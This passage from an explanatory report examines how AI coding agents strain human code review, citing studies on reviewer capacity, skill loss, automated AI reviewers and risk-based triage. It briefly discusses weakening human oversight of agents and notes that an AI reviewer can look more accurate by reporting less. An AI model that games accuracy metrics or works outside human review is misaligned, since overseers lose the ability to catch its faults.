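Studies that follow individual changes report less alarming results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) traced bugs in open-source projects to the commits that introduced them, and found that agent-written pull requests were generally no more likely than human-written ones to be the source. This agrees with Sawada and colleagues, who found fewer bug fixes in agent-written files. Faros compared whole teams, and teams that adopt AI heavily may also change in other ways, such as by taking on more ambitious work.

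### Half as many minutes per change

Even if AI-written changes are no worse than others, there are more of them. Suppose two senior engineers each spend 20 hours a week on review, which gives them 2,400 minutes between them, and their colleagues submit 80 changes. With AI, the colleagues submit 160. The time available for each change falls by half:

$$\frac{2400}{80} = 30 \text{ minutes} \qquad\qquad \frac{2400}{160} = 15 \text{ minutes}$$

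The doubling is an assumption, since METR's trials leave it uncertain how much AI speeds up experienced developers. But changes may also get bigger. Faros reports that pull requests grew by 51% in size. Combined with the doubling, that growth would leave the engineers a third as much time to review each line.

They could insist on 30 minutes per change, but the queue would grow by 80 changes a week, and after a month the backlog would amount to four weeks of their reviewing time. Reviewing everything at the old pace would take another 40 hours a week, or one more senior engineer reviewing full-time. That may be worth paying for if the extra changes are valuable, but if half of them are features that nobody needed, it would be cheaper not to make them.

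Reviewers already seem to be giving each line of code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had left on pull requests in early 2024. For pull requests with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%. The share of those pull requests that people reviewed at all stayed at about 80%, so reviewers were still approving changes but commenting less on each line.

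Reviewers may have left fewer comments because automated tools had already caught the minor faults or because the code needed less correction, so the fall does not necessarily mean that review got worse. Comments fell on both kinds of pull request, which also suggests a more general cause, although some AI use probably went undetected.

Counting reviews would not reveal a change like this. In an October 2026 memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed as measures of engineers' work. Terkowitz also says that such measures have so far correlated well with the results that matter to Amazon, but does not give the data.

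*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered its developers to double their output. If hurried reviewers were letting more faults through in AI-written changes, the developers who submitted those changes should have submitted more bug fixes afterwards. Within a week of an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same codebase than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so people who used AI were busier in general. The researchers estimate the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

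This is mildly reassuring about obvious bugs. But the researchers looked only at fixes that the same author made within two weeks at most, so they could have missed problems like a second copy of the tax rule. That copy would cause no trouble until the rate changed, perhaps a year later, when somebody else might have to deal with it.

### Do reviewers still understand the code?

A reviewer can usually ask whoever wrote a change why it works the way it does, but if an agent wrote it, the person who submitted it may not know. Osmani cites a study of online discussions in which one developer complained of being the first human to look at the code in a pull request. He suggests having agents attach a record of what they intended and which options they rejected. That would help reviewers understand the agent's reasons, but not whether anyone needed the change.

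AI may also interfere with how reviewers learn their skills. Shen and Tamkin tested AI's effect on learning in a 2026 experiment for Anthropic, which *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarise. They asked 52 software developers to work with an unfamiliar programming library and randomly chose who could use AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, and had not finished the work significantly faster. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI user did worse than about 77% of those who worked without it.

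Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings showed that the AI users who delegated the work learned least, while those who engaged with it, for example by asking for explanations, lost little. They did not assign these habits at random, so keener learners may simply have asked more questions. In a different trial, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who used it to explain concepts.

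The experiment tested learning over a short period, not code review. A senior engineer does not lose 15 years' experience by approving an agent's work for a month. The result matters more for the people who would replace that engineer. If juniors delegate most of their work and seniors spend their days approving it, a company could eventually have too few people with the skill to review code well.

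Reviewers' attention is another limit. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president in Amazon's security division, argues that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well but soon do the job badly. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes his comparison with hospital staff who stop responding to alarms because most are false. Brandwine prefers tight limits on what agents can do, full records of what they did, and a named person responsible for each agent. He bases his argument on an analogy and professional experience, not measurements of reviewers. Hembree also notes that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that its customers could run many more of them without human approval at each step.

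To measure how well people review, researchers would have to plant faults in AI-written changes and count the faults that reviewers find. No published experiment seems to have done this with senior engineers. In the closest experiment, by Oertel and colleagues, participants found more planted errors in short functions they had written alone than in ones they had written with AI.

### Automated review

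*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments that tested AI reviewers in this way, using sets of five short Python functions with one fault each. Claude found every textbook fault, such as an incorrect rule for leap years, in every run. For faults that only someone familiar with the business would recognise, detection by four AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function and the model. In the online shop, an AI reviewer would probably spot a loop that stops one item too early, but it could not check that tax on refunds is rounded down, as the tax office requires, unless someone had documented that rule.

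Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared four ways of setting up an AI reviewer on eight cases with planted faults, running each case three times per setup. The worst setup found the fault in 9 of 24 runs and the best in 22. Three runs of one case provide less information than three separate cases, because a reviewer that finds a fault once will probably find it again. The best setup's lead of 22 to 14 over another is significant if all the runs are treated as independent (p = 0.017), but not after a correction for the repeated cases (p = 0.0625). Kwon estimates that a clear answer would need 12 to 25 cases.

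An AI reviewer that finds every fault may still be of little use if it also flags good code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers caught planted flaws in statistical scripts almost every time, but also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts. If 5 of 100 changes were faulty, a reviewer with those error rates that caught all five would also flag between 16 and 48 good ones. A senior engineer would then have to check warnings that were mostly false. The hospital staff Brandwine describes learned to ignore their alarms for this reason.

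Some tools in commercial use seem to be more selective. Osmani reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings from the company's Code Review tool as incorrect, and that the share of its pull requests receiving a substantive review rose from 16% to 54%. Both figures come from Anthropic itself, and neither counts the faults the tool missed. Kwon points out that a reviewer can raise its accuracy just by reporting less.

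Osmani recommends using two different AI reviewers, based on one engineer's trial of four tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, 93.4% of which were flagged by only one tool. Each tool may find real faults that the others miss, but false alarms and matters of taste would produce the same lack of overlap. The summary doesn't include how many of the findings were real.

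### Smaller changes and review by risk

Making changes smaller is common advice, and some indirect evidence supports it. Osmani describes a study of 33,707 agent-written pull requests in which researchers could use simple signals, such as file types and the size of the change, to predict which ones would take a lot of reviewing. Asdaque and colleagues found that the group with larger pull requests had fewer accepted. But neither study split large changes into small ones to see whether reviewers then found more faults.

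In the capacity example, splitting each change in two would leave 320 changes with seven and a half minutes each, so the engineers would have no more time per line than before. Smaller changes save time only if they are easier to follow or if the limit leads agents to add less unneeded code. Smaller changes can also hide a design that is gradually getting worse, as with the shop's delivery options.

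Focusing human review on risky changes frees up time. Suppose that 100 of the 160 weekly changes are low-risk, such as corrections to the text of a page. If automated checks cover most of the review and engineers spend five minutes on each of these changes, they have 1,900 minutes left for the other 60, or almost 32 minutes each. That is slightly more time per change than they had before output doubled. Where a team can turn a design rule into an automatic check, as OpenAI's engineers did, some changes may not need even those five minutes.

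Osmani works in a similar way on his own open-source projects. He has an agent sort incoming pull requests by risk, confirms the ones it labels safe, and spends most of his time on the others. He considers this the main reason he can keep up, but he has not published a count of the faults that got through. The study of 33,707 pull requests supports only part of the method, because it predicted review effort rather than the damage a change could do.

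The arithmetic also depends on sorting changes correctly by risk. If five risky changes a week end up in the low-risk group, each gets five minutes of review instead of 32. Size is a poor guide to risk, since a one-line change to the tax rate affects every order. Under Amazon's reported reset, any change that touches a critical system needs two reviews, so nobody has to judge the risk of each change. This rule is simpler and harder to get wrong, but senior engineers spend time on trivial changes to critical systems, and risky changes to other systems get no extra review.

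Engineers can also move their review to before any code is written. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who works alone and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen has largely stopped reading code. He writes detailed plans, lets 20 to 30 agents work from them for hours, and relies on automated checks before merging. His example shows that one very experienced person can work at that speed, but it doesn't show whether the resulting programs will be easy to change. Still, the Senior SWE-Bench results with hints suggest that an hour of a senior engineer's time may sometimes be more useful before the agent starts than after it finishes.
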